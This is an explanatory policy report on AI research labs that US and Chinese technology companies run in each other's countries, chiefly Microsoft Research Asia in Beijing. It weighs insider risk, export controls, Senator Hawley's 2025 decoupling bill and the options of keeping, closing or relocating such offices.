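# AI research offices inside rival states: access, insider risk, export controls and safety norms

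## What these offices are and which ones have existed

An AI research office in a rival state is a laboratory that a technology company runs inside a country that the company's home government treats as a strategic adversary. Most known cases involve the United States and China. American companies have done AI research in Beijing and Shanghai since the late 1990s, and Chinese companies have hired researchers in California and around Seattle. Nearly all of these are large companies that did AI research alongside many other activities, such as running search engines, cloud services or online shops. Specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models, play only a small part in this history.

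For years these offices attracted little suspicion. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Protocol (*Microsoft helped build AI in China. Chinese AI helped build Microsoft*, 2022) that before 2018 people would have considered close links between Microsoft's Beijing lab and the Chinese government a major advantage. By 2022, Triolo said, Washington clearly saw them as a major drawback. The lab was still in Beijing, doing much the same kind of work, but relations between the two governments had changed. A company can therefore end up with an office in a rival state because a country where it already operates becomes a rival.

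US officials have since asked Microsoft whether its lab in China is tenable, as Weise, Metz and McCabe reported for the New York Times in *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024). A company can keep such an office under restrictions, close it, or move its staff to a third country. Choosing among these options requires some shared terms and a clear account of which offices have existed.

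### The terms

A research office is a site where a firm's staff do AI research or develop models. Sales offices, customer support and factories do not count, even when they belong to an AI company. Some sites are hard to classify. For example, Microsoft built a much larger engineering organisation around its Beijing lab to turn research into products, and some of those engineers also work on AI.

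The risk from such an office depends largely on what its staff can access. The most sensitive thing is usually a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. Weights are stored as computer files, which can leak. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer has no practical way to get the copy back.

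Most people who use a model never hold its weights. They have API access, which means they send requests to the company's servers and get answers back. (An API, or application programming interface, is the agreed format for such requests.) The company keeps the weights, can record the requests, and can cut off a customer or a whole country. A researcher in Beijing might have the weights of an American model, only API access to it, or neither, and the security risks in these three cases are very different.

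API access also doesn't depend on having an office, so closing a laboratory would not by itself end it. OpenAI does not serve China, but Microsoft sells Chinese corporate customers access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, according to *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window*, an August 2026 Reuters report published in The Standard.

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or damages what they can reach, willingly or under pressure. It is narrower than the worries people usually raise about these labs. Weise and colleagues listed three hypothetical dangers in Microsoft's case: China could hack the lab, China could infiltrate it by other means, or researchers could leave for Chinese companies that work closely with the government. An outside hacker is not an insider, and a researcher who resigns and takes only skill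 and experience to a new employer has not stolen anything, though the employer may still benefit.

Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. "Technology" here includes know-how, so a company can export something by emailing a design or explaining a process. Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rules can therefore apply to an American lab in Beijing, a Chinese company's lab in California, and an American lab in California that employs Chinese citizens.

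Apart from what the law requires, a company may set its own project restrictions, which limit the topics, systems and partners an office can work with. Microsoft calls its restrictions "guardrails".

### Microsoft Research Asia

The best documented of these offices is Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft opened in Beijing as Microsoft Research, China. On 4 November 1998, the company announced that it planned to invest about $80 million in the lab over six years (Microsoft, 1998). The lab had five employees at the time, and Microsoft expected it to have 100 within a few years. It was Microsoft's second research lab abroad, after one in Cambridge, England. Bill Gates chose Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born computer scientist known for his work on speech recognition, to build it.

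Chinese officials attended the launch. Wu Jichuan, the minister of information industry, endorsed such foreign research centres because they would speed up China's development in information technology and help train scientists. Microsoft promised to work closely with the government, universities and research institutes, and to support China in developing "a strong IT industry". Helping China was therefore a publicly stated aim from the first day, and if China did gain from the lab, that was something Microsoft set out to achieve, although nobody at the launch was talking about models with today's abilities.

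Microsoft set out its commercial reasons for choosing Beijing in a feature published the following day. One was the difficulty of typing Chinese, which has more than 5,000 distinct written symbols. Lee thought that combinations of speech, pen and new input devices could get round the keyboard. He argued that researchers living in China would better understand the needs of Chinese users and could make computers easier to use while the market was still growing. Buyers in mainland China took more than 1.5 million personal computers in the first half of 1998, and forecasters expected shipments of 8.3 million in 2000.

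The other reason was the supply of researchers. By Microsoft's count, Tsinghua University, Peking University and the computing institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences together had more than 3,500 leading computer scientists who held doctorates or were studying for them. The company planned to hire some and to work with others through joint projects, lectures and publications. Its research agenda covered speech, vision, graphics, natural language and multimedia. Most of that would now count as AI, though in 1998 Microsoft presented it mainly as a way to make computers simpler to use.

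Xconomy's *Microsoft Research Asia Turns 10, Looks to Innovate in Multimedia, Cloud Computing* speculates that Gates saw the lab as a fairly low-risk venture whose large upside was access to top researchers and goodwill in a country with a huge potential market. The writer thought the venture had succeeded. By its tenth anniversary, the lab was Microsoft's largest outside its Redmond headquarters.

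The lab attracted researchers partly because of how Microsoft funded it. Eric Chang, a senior director who joined soon after the founding, said in Microsoft's account of the lab's first twenty years that the money came entirely from the corporate budget. He claimed that researchers at other companies could spend 30 to 80 percent of their time lobbying for outside grants or money from product teams, and that this pushed them towards projects with results due within a year or so. These figures come from a manager in company publicity, so they deserve some caution. But the funding helps explain how the lab recruited people who might otherwise have stayed in universities. Baining Guo, who joined in 1999 and later became deputy managing director, described himself at the time as "a diehard academic". The researchers also published openly, as academics do.

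Microsoft used the lab's openly published research in its own products. It set up an Advanced Technology Center next to the lab to turn research into products faster, and planned for 80 engineers and developers there in the first year. By then, Microsoft counted more than 70 important contributions from the Beijing researchers to its products, including the handling of handwritten "digital ink" in the Tablet PC. Later work went into Bing, Windows, Xbox and the Azure cloud, according to Protocol. In 2018 the lab announced a system that could read a document and answer questions about it roughly as well as a person, and another that translated Chinese news sentences into English as well as a bilingual human.

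Some of the lab's work went directly to Chinese organisations. In 2017 a manager at China Energy Group approached the lab, and Xianyuan Zhan, then an associate researcher at the lab, helped the company use AI to run its coal-fired power stations more efficiently. The next year Microsoft opened an AI Innovation Center in Shanghai with the government of the city's Xuhui District and a state-owned business group. Neither project was secret, and the district's mayor publicly praised the Shanghai partnership.

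### How big the lab is

Published figures for the lab's size differ a good deal, mostly because people count different groups. Weise and colleagues reported 200 people in January 2024. Fourteen months earlier, Protocol reported more than 300 scientists and engineers in Beijing and Shanghai. Shrinkage may explain some of the gap, but the lab had also described itself some years earlier as having more than 200 scientists, plus over 300 visiting scholars and students. Most likely, the lower figure covers researchers and the higher one adds engineers.

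A figure of 800 also circulates, but it doesn't fit either count and could be reached only by adding visitors or engineers from outside the lab. In 2006 Microsoft grouped its development work in the region into an Asia-Pacific R&D Group, which by Protocol's count had 6,000 scientists and engineers across four mainland cities, Taiwan and Japan. The research office itself is therefore best counted at 200 to 300 people, and the development organisation around it at 6,000.

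Microsoft said in 2018 that it had spent more than $1 billion on research and development in China over the preceding ten years. That sum covers all of its development work in the country, and no public breakdown shows the lab's share.

### Where the lab stands now

The lab is still open in China. Microsoft's page about the lab gives addresses in Beijing and Shanghai and also lists staff in Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong. Microsoft's job advert *Senior/Principal Researcher* (2026), dated 1 September, includes the phrase "major sites in Beijing and Shanghai", which suggests that the newer sites have not replaced the old ones.

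Accounts differ on whether Microsoft has considered closing the lab. In 2024 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said there had been no discussion of closing it, while four people told Weise and colleagues that the idea of shutting or moving it had come up and that the company's leaders wanted to keep it. Two years later, two people told Reuters that Microsoft had considered closure and had chosen to relocate some of its top researchers. These anonymous sources could be wrong, but the two separate reports largely agree.

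Early in 2025 Microsoft closed a Shanghai site that worked on AI and on connected household and industrial devices, according to *Microsoft venture Wicresoft to halt China operations, lay off staff, report says*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity. That site was separate from the Shanghai branch of Microsoft Research Asia, which remained on the company's list.

### Google, Amazon and IBM

Microsoft was early, but other companies soon followed. Fewer than 20 multinational firms had research institutions in China before 1997, and by 2005 there were 750, according to Chinese commerce ministry figures cited by The Abacus, a newsletter on AI in Asia. Those figures cover every kind of research, from medicines to cars, and only a handful of the sites did AI research that was known outside the company.

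In December 2017, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist of Google AI, announced a Google centre for basic AI research in Beijing, which she would lead with Jia Li, the head of research and development at Google's cloud AI business. In *Opening the Google AI China Center*, Li (2017) justified the centre almost entirely by China's AI talent. She noted that Chinese authors had contributed 43 percent of the content of the top 100 AI journals in 2015, and that Chinese researchers had made up most of the winning teams in the previous three years of the ImageNet Challenge, an image-recognition contest. The centre would publish its own research and also fund and sponsor AI conferences and workshops in China.

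Google later added a note to the top of Li's post, explaining that it had disbanded the "small" centre two years after launching it and stating, "We do not conduct AI research in China." Google gave no headcount in either the original announcement or the note. The post still includes Li's statement that the science of AI has no borders.

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, opened its Shanghai AI Research Institute in 2018, during China's first World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Zhang Zheng, a professor at NYU Shanghai, led it. According to the Chinese technology news site TechNode, the institute worked on graph neural networks, which learn from data made of items and the links between them, such as people in a social network or atoms in a molecule. Its staff contributed to the Deep Graph Library, free software for building these networks. The institute was small, and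 Amazon never disclosed its headcount.

The evidence that Amazon's institute closed in 2025 is limited. Wang Minjie, a scientist there, wrote on social media that Amazon was dissolving it. Amazon confirmed staff cuts to Caixin, a Chinese business publication, but did not directly confirm that the whole institute was closing. It is reasonable to treat the institute as closed, because Wang was in a position to know and no sign of later work there has surfaced.

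IBM is the least documented of the four. It had run research in China since the 1990s and cut its research and development teams there in 2024. TechNode mentioned the cuts only in passing, in a report on Amazon.

| Western firm's site in China | Opened | Research staff | Main work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research Asia, Beijing, with a second site in Shanghai since 2018 | 1998 | About 200 to 300 | Speech, vision, language, graphics, computing systems | Open, with newer sites in Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong |
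| Google AI China Center, Beijing | 2017 | "Small"; no figure | Basic AI research, support for conferences | Disbanded after two years |
| Amazon Web Services Shanghai AI Research Institute | 2018 | Never disclosed | Graph neural networks, open-source software | Closed in 2025 by a scientist's account; Amazon confirmed only staff cuts |
| IBM research and development teams | 1990s | No reliable figure for AI researchers | Computing research and product development | Cut back in 2024 |

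Two of the four companies never published a headcount for their lab, and IBM's AI researchers are hard to count separately from its other staff. General claims about Western AI offices in China therefore depend heavily on evidence from Microsoft, which is a problem because Microsoft is unusual. It complied with censorship requirements that Google would not accept, built some of the closest government relations of any foreign technology company, and kept its lab open for 28 years, while Google's lasted two years and Amazon's about seven.

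### Chinese firms' sites in the West

Chinese companies later expanded their AI research into North America and Europe. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, opened an AI lab in Silicon Valley in 2014 under Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist. Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, opened a lab near Seattle in 2017, and the online retailer Alibaba announced American sites for its research academy the same year. Huawei, which makes phones and network equipment, has placed AI researchers in Canada and Europe. The most recent arrival is Seed, the model-building group of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Seed dates from 2023 and has recruited in the United States.

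The two groups of offices were set up for different reasons. Microsoft and Google went to Beijing because talent was plentiful there, and Microsoft also wanted a market. Baidu went to California to hire people who already led the field. Seed differs from both groups because it aims to build large general models, which makes its work closer to that of OpenAI or Anthropic than that of any office in the table above.

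### The developers of frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given date. Two of their Western developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have never announced a research site in China. This is weaker evidence than an explicit statement that they have none, but a working laboratory would be hard to hide for long because it needs job adverts, premises and authors on papers.

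Google once had a lab in Beijing, but it belonged to Google AI. DeepMind was then a separate London-based company under the same parent. The two research organisations merged into Google DeepMind in 2023, several years after the Beijing lab had closed. Google's note that it does no AI research in China doesn't name DeepMind, but it seems to cover the whole company.

The dates of these cases affect what we can learn from them. Google disbanded its centre about three years before ChatGPT appeared. Amazon's institute lasted into the period of large language models but was known for a different branch of the field. Only Microsoft's lab worked on closely related problems throughout, but Microsoft's partner OpenAI built the frontier model, GPT-4, and Microsoft kept its researchers in China off the small teams that had early access to it. By contrast, two people told Weise and colleagues that researchers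 at the Vancouver outpost could use OpenAI's systems freely.

There is no known case of a Western company training a frontier model in China or keeping a frontier model's weights at a research office there. The old offices are good evidence about where researchers go when they leave and what a host country learns from two decades of open research. This evidence applies fairly directly to today's models, since Microsoft's Beijing researchers helped develop the kind of AI that later led to chatbots. But they are poor evidence about whether a company could keep a frontier model's weights safe in Beijing. Even a spotless security record would not settle that, because a lab that published most of its work had much less to steal.

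## Three views: keep the offices under restrictions, close them, or move the staff

Most of the public argument about these offices concerns Microsoft's lab in Beijing, apart from a fierce dispute in 2019 over Google's. Microsoft's executives have been the main advocates of keeping an office open under restrictions, while US senators, generals and former security officials have been the main advocates of closing one. Few people publicly advocate moving the staff abroad, but Microsoft has partly done it. All three views depend on guesses about where researchers would go if they could no longer work for an American company in China.

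### Keeping the offices under restrictions

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the company's position in a statement for *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China*: "Guardrails and controls are critical, while engagement remains vital." He added that countries succeed when they learn from the world. Bill Gates has backed the lab for years. Inside the company, Peter Lee and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, have defended it by pointing to critical technological breakthroughs made there, according to two people who spoke to the newspaper.

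Microsoft (2023) explained its reasons more fully in written answers to senators. It argued that American technology leadership serves national security, and that the lab helps by providing "access to world-class talent" and by keeping the company "at the heart of the global tech ecosystem". It also said the lab makes its research public and that its controls on AI work in China go further than US law requires. Asked how much it had invested in AI in China, Microsoft gave no figure, replying that it accounts for AI spending by business unit, not by region.

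The talent argument has the best evidence. *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity* (Heston and Zwetsloot, 2020), a study for a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 62 AI labs belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft in October 2019. Only 20 were in the United States, and about 10 percent were in China. Companies nearly always gave local talent as a main reason for choosing a site. The managing director of Microsoft Research Asia said that if the company hired only in the United States, "we know we won't hire enough", and doubted that all the best researchers would ever move there. Another Microsoft Research representative said that some recruits in China and India would normally have been hired in Redmond, Boston or New York but could not get visas.

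Those two statements support different policies. A company needs an office in China to hire good researchers who don't want to leave, but easier visas or an office in Canada would work as well for those who want to leave and can't get an American visa. Heston and Zwetsloot concluded that looser immigration rules would reduce US companies' AI research abroad but not end it. They also noted that companies are reluctant to admit that cost matters. In a 2013 survey, US information and communications companies spent nearly twice as much per research employee at home as abroad. Talent is probably the main reason for these offices, but companies have an interest in presenting it as the only one.

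Another argument for keeping the offices is that closing them would not cut China off from the research. *AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023) introduces an interview with two researchers from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, by quoting the claim that leading-edge results "live on the internet for everyone in the world to access". Chinese readers can get a lab's published papers whether the lab is in Beijing or Seattle.

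Matt Sheehan, one of the two researchers interviewed, had already examined this argument through a single case in MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019). The case was a 2015 paper from Microsoft's Beijing lab on ResNet, a method that made it practical to build neural networks with many more layers, which improved their performance on tasks such as image recognition. The paper was the most cited across all academic fields between 2014 and mid-2019. The team put it online immediately after winning an international image-recognition contest, and Microsoft's competitors soon adopted the method. Sheehan thought any head start for Microsoft was probably short.

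Sheehan then asked what would have happened if the US government had made Microsoft close the lab in 2012. Two of the paper's four authors had been working together for three years by then. They might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters and published the same result there. Or they might have joined Baidu, which founded a deep learning institute in 2013, and would probably still have published it. In the worst case for the United States, a government or military laboratory in China would have developed the method and kept it secret. Sheehan did not claim to know which outcome was most likely, and called for better data and for policies that use "the scalpel" more than "the hammer".

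Sheehan also wrote that China's AI industry would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never founded the lab. People on either side can cite the essay, because founding a lab and closing it fourteen years later are different decisions. By 2012 China had skilled researchers and a large company ready to hire them, so closing the lab would have released people it had already helped to train. This is a good reason to expect little from closing an old office, but a weaker reason to open a new one. The point about publication applies only to what a company publishes, not to model weights or unpublished training methods.

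The newest full statement of this view is *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. It covers American technology companies in general and mostly discusses sales and factories, but two of its arguments apply to research offices. First, an American employer can be an "offramp" that takes China's best engineers out of the Chinese system, either through internal transfers or because the company's reputation attracts them. Second, an office can be a "listening post" where a company learns what local competitors and customers are doing.

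ITIF's examples of listening posts are Caterpillar, the construction machinery maker, and Ford, which redesigned a car's digital dashboard after feedback from Chinese customers. Neither example is close to AI research. Heston and Zwetsloot looked for signs that companies put AI labs abroad to scout for technology, and the only company statements they found were about Microsoft's labs in Israel. Microsoft's later remark about the global tech ecosystem is close to the idea, but the company didn't name anything it learned in Beijing that it would otherwise have missed.

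ITIF also argues that if American companies left, Chinese companies would take their customers. This matters less for Microsoft than for most companies, because China provides about 1.5 percent of its sales, or roughly $3 billion a year, and Microsoft could in principle keep selling software there without a research lab. The equivalent worry about closing a lab is that Chinese companies would hire its staff.

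ITIF does accept narrow, clearly defined restrictions on advanced technologies and on dealings with listed companies. It cites a poll in which 46 percent of Americans supported banning investment in China only for advanced technologies, 12 percent wanted a complete ban, and 18 percent wanted no ban. But AI would be near the top of most lists of advanced technologies, so the poll offers little support for keeping an AI lab there.

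### Closing them

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has been the most persistent advocate of closing the offices. At a Senate hearing in September 2023, he asked Smith whether Microsoft would close its centres in Beijing and Shanghai. According to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, Smith answered, "I don't think that will accomplish what you are asking us." Hawley said Microsoft was recruiting thousands of people from Chinese state bodies and sending them back. Smith confirmed that the company had about 10,000 employees in China but denied that staff were moving back and forth in this way.

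When Smith mentioned how little of Microsoft's revenue came from China, Hawley replied that the company could afford to leave. Smith asked whether leaving would be right, and Hawley said yes, because of the Chinese government's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. Smith then argued that General Motors' trade secrets in China would be safer in a data centre run by an American company than one run by a Chinese company. That is a reason for Microsoft to sell cloud services in China, but it has no obvious bearing on a research lab. Hawley pointed out that Microsoft was doing "a lot more than just protecting data".

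Four months later, Hawley responded to news that Microsoft was debating the lab's future by posting, "Easy. Shut it down." He added that no American company should work with China on AI in any way, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War* reported. Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House committee on China, had recently criticised Smith for meeting China's commerce minister, and warned that the Communist Party would use AI for "evil techno-totalitarian purposes".

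Part of the case for leaving is moral. Smith's allies often reply that leaving would change nothing. ITIF says that human rights in China do not improve when American companies leave. In *Google China 2.0 and the Ethics of AI Engagement* (2018), an earlier MacroPolo essay on Google's lab, Sheehan wrote that Chinese experts and security agencies already had the tools for comprehensive surveillance. Both statements may be true without answering Hawley, because a person can refuse to take part in a wrong even when it would go ahead without them. Evidence about the lab's effects won't settle that disagreement, though it can show how closely the lab's work was connected to the abuses.

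A further, practical argument for closure is that restrictions protect a company only to the extent that its staff are free to apply them. In June 2024 Smith told a House hearing that if the Chinese government wanted to sue somebody, it should sue him. Carlos Gimenez, a Republican from Florida, replied, "In China, they don't sue you, man. They arrest you" (The Washington Times, 2024). Microsoft can write rules for its staff and defend them in court, but it cannot stop the police from detaining them.

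Two former security officials added objections in The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Paul Rosenzweig, who worked at the Department of Homeland Security, said that America's advantage over China was its capacity for new ideas, and that American companies were wasting some of it by doing AI work in China. Roger Cressey, formerly of the National Security Council, wanted to see exactly what rules companies like Microsoft followed and how they could refuse a Chinese request. There is no complete public list of what Microsoft has shared with Chinese organisations. Cressey's point is hard to dismiss, because Microsoft writes its own guardrails and outsiders mostly have to take its word that they work.

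### The 2019 dispute over Google

Google went through a shorter and louder argument five years before the one about Microsoft reached its height. In March 2019 Senator Hawley questioned Patrick Shanahan, the acting defence secretary, and General Joseph Dunford, the country's most senior military officer, about Google's work in China. Dunford first said that the work indirectly benefited the Chinese military, then corrected himself, saying, "It's more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military." Neither witness named a project, a partner or a technology in the transcript from Hawley's office, *In Exchange with Hawley...* (2019).

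Dunford explained himself a week later at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. He said that companies doing business in China typically have to accept a Communist Party cell, through which their intellectual property reaches the military. He saw no real difference between the party, the government and the armed forces. Nextgov's *'This is Not About Me and Google,' Says Dunford* (2019) reported that he meant the warning for all technology companies. He also expected AI to help the 6 percent of Chinese people in the party control the other 94 percent.

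Google replied, "We are not working with the Chinese military", and listed its work for the US government, including the Department of Defense, on cybersecurity, recruiting and health care. IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* carried the statement and reported that President Trump had accused Google on Twitter of helping China's military and not America's. After meeting Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, Trump announced that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. Military". Hawley was not satisfied and wrote to Google asking it to explain publicly what it did in China and how its work might benefit the Chinese government and military, according to Senator Hawley's office (2019).

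Google's denial that it worked directly with the Chinese military did not address Dunford's claim, which was that the military would benefit from the company's work through other people. But Dunford had not shown that any benefit had reached the military. Elsa Kania, who studied Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security, told IEEE Spectrum that public sources contained no definitive evidence of a direct benefit. She still thought the risk was real. Some of Google's current and potential partners, including Tsinghua and Fudan universities, were committed to "military-civil fusion", a national strategy for turning civilian technology to military use. She added that the same concern applied to other American companies and universities in China.

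Peter Thiel reopened the argument in July. Thiel, a technology investor and Trump supporter, had been an early backer of DeepMind and sat on the board of Facebook, a Google competitor. He asked how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated Google's AI work and accused the company of a "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with China's military, Fox Business' *Google denies Peter Thiel's allegation of 'treasonous' links to China* reported. Google called the allegations baseless and repeated that it did not work with the Chinese military. Trump praised Thiel and promised that his administration would take a look, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2019).

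Thiel (2019) made a more careful case two weeks later in *Good for Google, Bad for America*. He argued that AI is at its core a military technology, because ordinary uses such as computer vision and data analysis help any army gather intelligence. He called it shocking that Google had opened a lab in Beijing at about the time it was giving up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video. He wrote that the Communist Party had added civil-military fusion to its constitution in 2017, and that this "mandates that all research done in China be shared" with the armed forces.

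That last claim goes too far. Kania described the strategy as an effort to mobilise the technology industry for military innovation, and Hawley's own bill, discussed below, defines it as a strategy "aiming to mobilize non-military resources and expertise". A government can have that aim without receiving every result from every laboratory in the country. Thiel quoted a principle to show how much any particular lab contributes, but that is a question of fact.

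Thiel could have used a better argument from Sheehan's 2018 essay for MacroPolo, which pointed out that almost any advance in basic AI research has both civilian and military or police uses. Improvements that help a program play the board game Go can also help a camera recognise faces in a crowded station. Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and papers published in California reach Beijing. Sheehan concluded that any firewall around Google's new lab would leak. This weakens the case for project restrictions, because general methods can be used for facial recognition even if the lab is banned from working on it. It also weakens the case for closure, since most of the leaks he described would continue without the lab.

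### What Hawley's bill would forbid

On 29 January 2025, Senator Hawley introduced a bill to end this kind of work, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap AI model that sent American technology stocks down. In his office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), he said that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States".

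The U.S. Senate bill *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would forbid a "United States person" from intentionally doing AI research or development anywhere in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It would also forbid AI research anywhere in the world for, on behalf of or in collaboration with an "entity of concern", or with a Chinese citizen who works for one. Attempting, conspiring or helping to do any of this would also be an offence.

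The clause is broad mainly because of how it defines those two terms. A United States person includes American companies, universities and research institutions, as well as American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live or work. It also includes any company that one of these controls, which would include a Chinese subsidiary of Microsoft. An entity of concern is any university, research lab or company organised under Chinese law, even if it has no link to the armed forces. The term also covers companies with their headquarters or main place of business in China, along with the Chinese government, the Communist Party and the military. An American-owned lab incorporated in China would be both a United States person and an entity of concern.

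The bill defines AI just as broadly. After listing systems that learn or imitate human thought, it adds any other "system, software, or process that uses computation" to help make decisions, which, read literally, includes a spreadsheet. McGuireWoods' *Hawley Proposes Bill Limiting American and Chinese Interaction on AI*, a law firm's summary, noted that the bill could apply to basic search engines. It also reported critics' view that banning collaboration was unrealistic because American and Chinese researchers were already so closely connected.

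A separate clause would bar any United States person from transferring information about AI research within China, or directly to or from China. A researcher in Redmond would commit an offence by sending results to a colleague in Beijing or by passing on results that the colleague had sent. The clause makes no exception for published research. This is a serious problem because scientists share results mainly by publishing them, and the bill leaves it unclear whether putting a paper online counts as a direct transfer to China.

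The penalties would be heavy even for the largest companies:

| Who breaks the research or information ban | Fine | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| A company, university or other organisation | Up to $100 million | Loss of federal licences, contracts, grants and benefits; no federal financial assistance for five years |
| An officer, employee or other individual | Up to $1 million | The same losses and the same five-year bar |

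The government could also sue for an injunction, three times the damage done to the United States, and a further civil fine of the same size. The bill would make the offence an "aggravated felony" under immigration law, so a permanent resident convicted of it could face deportation. It sets no prison sentence for research itself, but separate bans on importing and exporting AI technology would carry the criminal penalties of existing export law, which include prison.

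For Microsoft, the loss of federal contracts would probably matter more than the fine. The company would also have little time to prepare, because the research ban has no delay. The import and export bans would start 180 days after the bill became law, and a ban on certain investments would start after a year. The investment ban is also narrower than the research ban and covers only Chinese AI organisations that help with military-civil fusion, develop surveillance or are implicated in human rights abuses. An American could therefore keep shares in a Chinese AI company outside those categories but could not write a paper with one of its employees.

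The bill would allow a company to move its people. The research ban would not cover a Chinese citizen who worked in Seattle for an American employer and had no role at a Chinese organisation. But the import ban would cover any AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, with no exception for a company's own earlier work. A team that moved to the United States after 180 days could therefore have to leave its unfinished projects behind.

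The bill has had no co-sponsors and no action since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2025). The legislation tracker LegiScan (2025) shows that it was referred to the Judiciary Committee and has no amendments on file. It will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Hawley didn't need co-sponsors to make his point, but the lack of any suggests that few senators wanted to go that far. The case for closing American research offices in China doesn't depend on this bill. A law could close them without also banning joint papers with Chinese universities.

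### Moving the staff

The third option, moving the staff, is based on the view that the researchers are worth keeping and that the risk comes from their location. A company that moves its researchers from Beijing to Vancouver keeps their skills and their experience of working together, and takes them out of the direct reach of Chinese police and regulators.

Microsoft has acted on part of this idea. *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* cites two people who said the Vancouver outpost was a backup in case more researchers had to leave China. In May 2024 the company asked 700 to 800 employees in China who worked on cloud computing and AI to consider jobs in other countries, including the United States, and let them stay if they preferred. GZERO Media read the offer as a sign that Microsoft doubted it could keep doing AI work in China for much longer. The offer went to far more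 people than the Beijing lab has on its research staff, so most of them must have worked elsewhere in the company.

ITIF also wants to get talented people out of China, and recommends faster green cards (permanent residence permits) for foreign graduates in computing and engineering. But it wants American companies to stay, because they find these people through their offices there. Moving everyone would bring out the researchers a company has already hired, but the company would lose the place where it meets future recruits. Microsoft's lab, for example, is beside Tsinghua University. Sheehan suggested in a 2019 essay for MacroPolo that Microsoft's largest gain from the ResNet paper may have been a better reputation among new computer science graduates.

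Moving the staff also assumes that enough researchers are willing to go. Many Chinese researchers already work abroad, and studies of leading papers have found that authors originally from China contribute at least as much to American AI research as authors from the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But those researchers chose to emigrate. Someone who took a job in Beijing, perhaps to stay near family, may be less willing to move to Canada. ITIF cites reports that Silicon Valley has become less attractive to Chinese engineers because they now have good careers at home. This supports ITIF's case for staying and makes a large relocation less likely to succeed.

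Moving staff also requires a country that will admit them. The visa problems that the Microsoft Research representative described are a reason to choose Canada over the United States. Heston and Zwetsloot mention a Canadian billboard in Silicon Valley that invited people with American visa problems to "Pivot to Canada", and they quote a Toronto immigration lawyer who said that US technology firms had opened Canadian offices to attract and keep workers. But Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, said immigration had played no part in the company's decision to open a lab in Montreal.

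Some staff will refuse to move. If the company lets them stay, it still has an office in China and most of the original problem. If it doesn't, they will look for work at Chinese companies, as they would have after a closure. Moving the staff is therefore likely to mean partly keeping the office or partly closing it, and how much better it is than a full closure depends on the share of people who accept.

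### What the Chinese government wants

The Chinese government has welcomed foreign research centres since the 1990s, as a minister's endorsement of Microsoft's lab showed, and this is still official policy. In January 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, circulated measures to encourage foreign companies to set up research and development centres. President Xi Jinping met Bill Gates in Beijing that June and called him "the first American friend I've met with this year".

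The Chinese government has sometimes required foreign companies to open research laboratories, not just invited them to. When Ford wanted to build a factory in China, the authorities required it to open a laboratory with at least 150 Chinese engineers, according to ITIF. Heston and Zwetsloot note that host governments in general may also offer cheap premises, subsidised electricity or lower taxes because they expect their own people and businesses to benefit. They add that a host's eagerness for foreign technology can expose companies to theft and to the cost of preventing it.

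China, like the United States, wants foreign knowledge but is wary of letting its own leave. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The change gave the government a say over any sale of TikTok, but the list applies to technology in China generally, so it could also cover work done at a foreign company's lab there. At talks in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on AI, GZERO Media reported.

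ITIF argues that Chinese policy is mostly hostile to foreign companies in the long run, because the Communist Party wants self-reliance in technology and tolerates foreign competitors only until Chinese companies can serve the whole market. It also says that Beijing sees the departure of top researchers to American employers as a brain drain. If so, Chinese officials have had to weigh that loss against the training and technology that the labs bring. They have kept encouraging foreign companies to open research centres, which suggests that they expect China to gain overall. Both countries can benefit from the same lab, so the United States doesn't necessarily lose.

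### The questions that divide the views

People who hold these views disagree partly about values, such as whether an American company should work at all in a country that persecutes a minority. Much of the rest turns on questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Could staff in these offices reach model weights or other secrets, or mainly work that the company was going to publish?
- Does an office in a rival state make theft and coercion more likely than they would be if the same people worked for the company elsewhere?
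- Can one office obey American rules on exports and investment and Chinese rules on data and technology at the same time?
- Did the company's home country or the host country gain more from the research and from the people who left?
- How many researchers will move abroad when their employer asks them to, and where do the others go?
- Do these offices bring shared habits of testing AI systems and limiting their dangers into the host country?
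- When companies closed such offices, was it for security reasons or for ordinary business ones?

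## What staff in these offices could reach: models, weights and computing power

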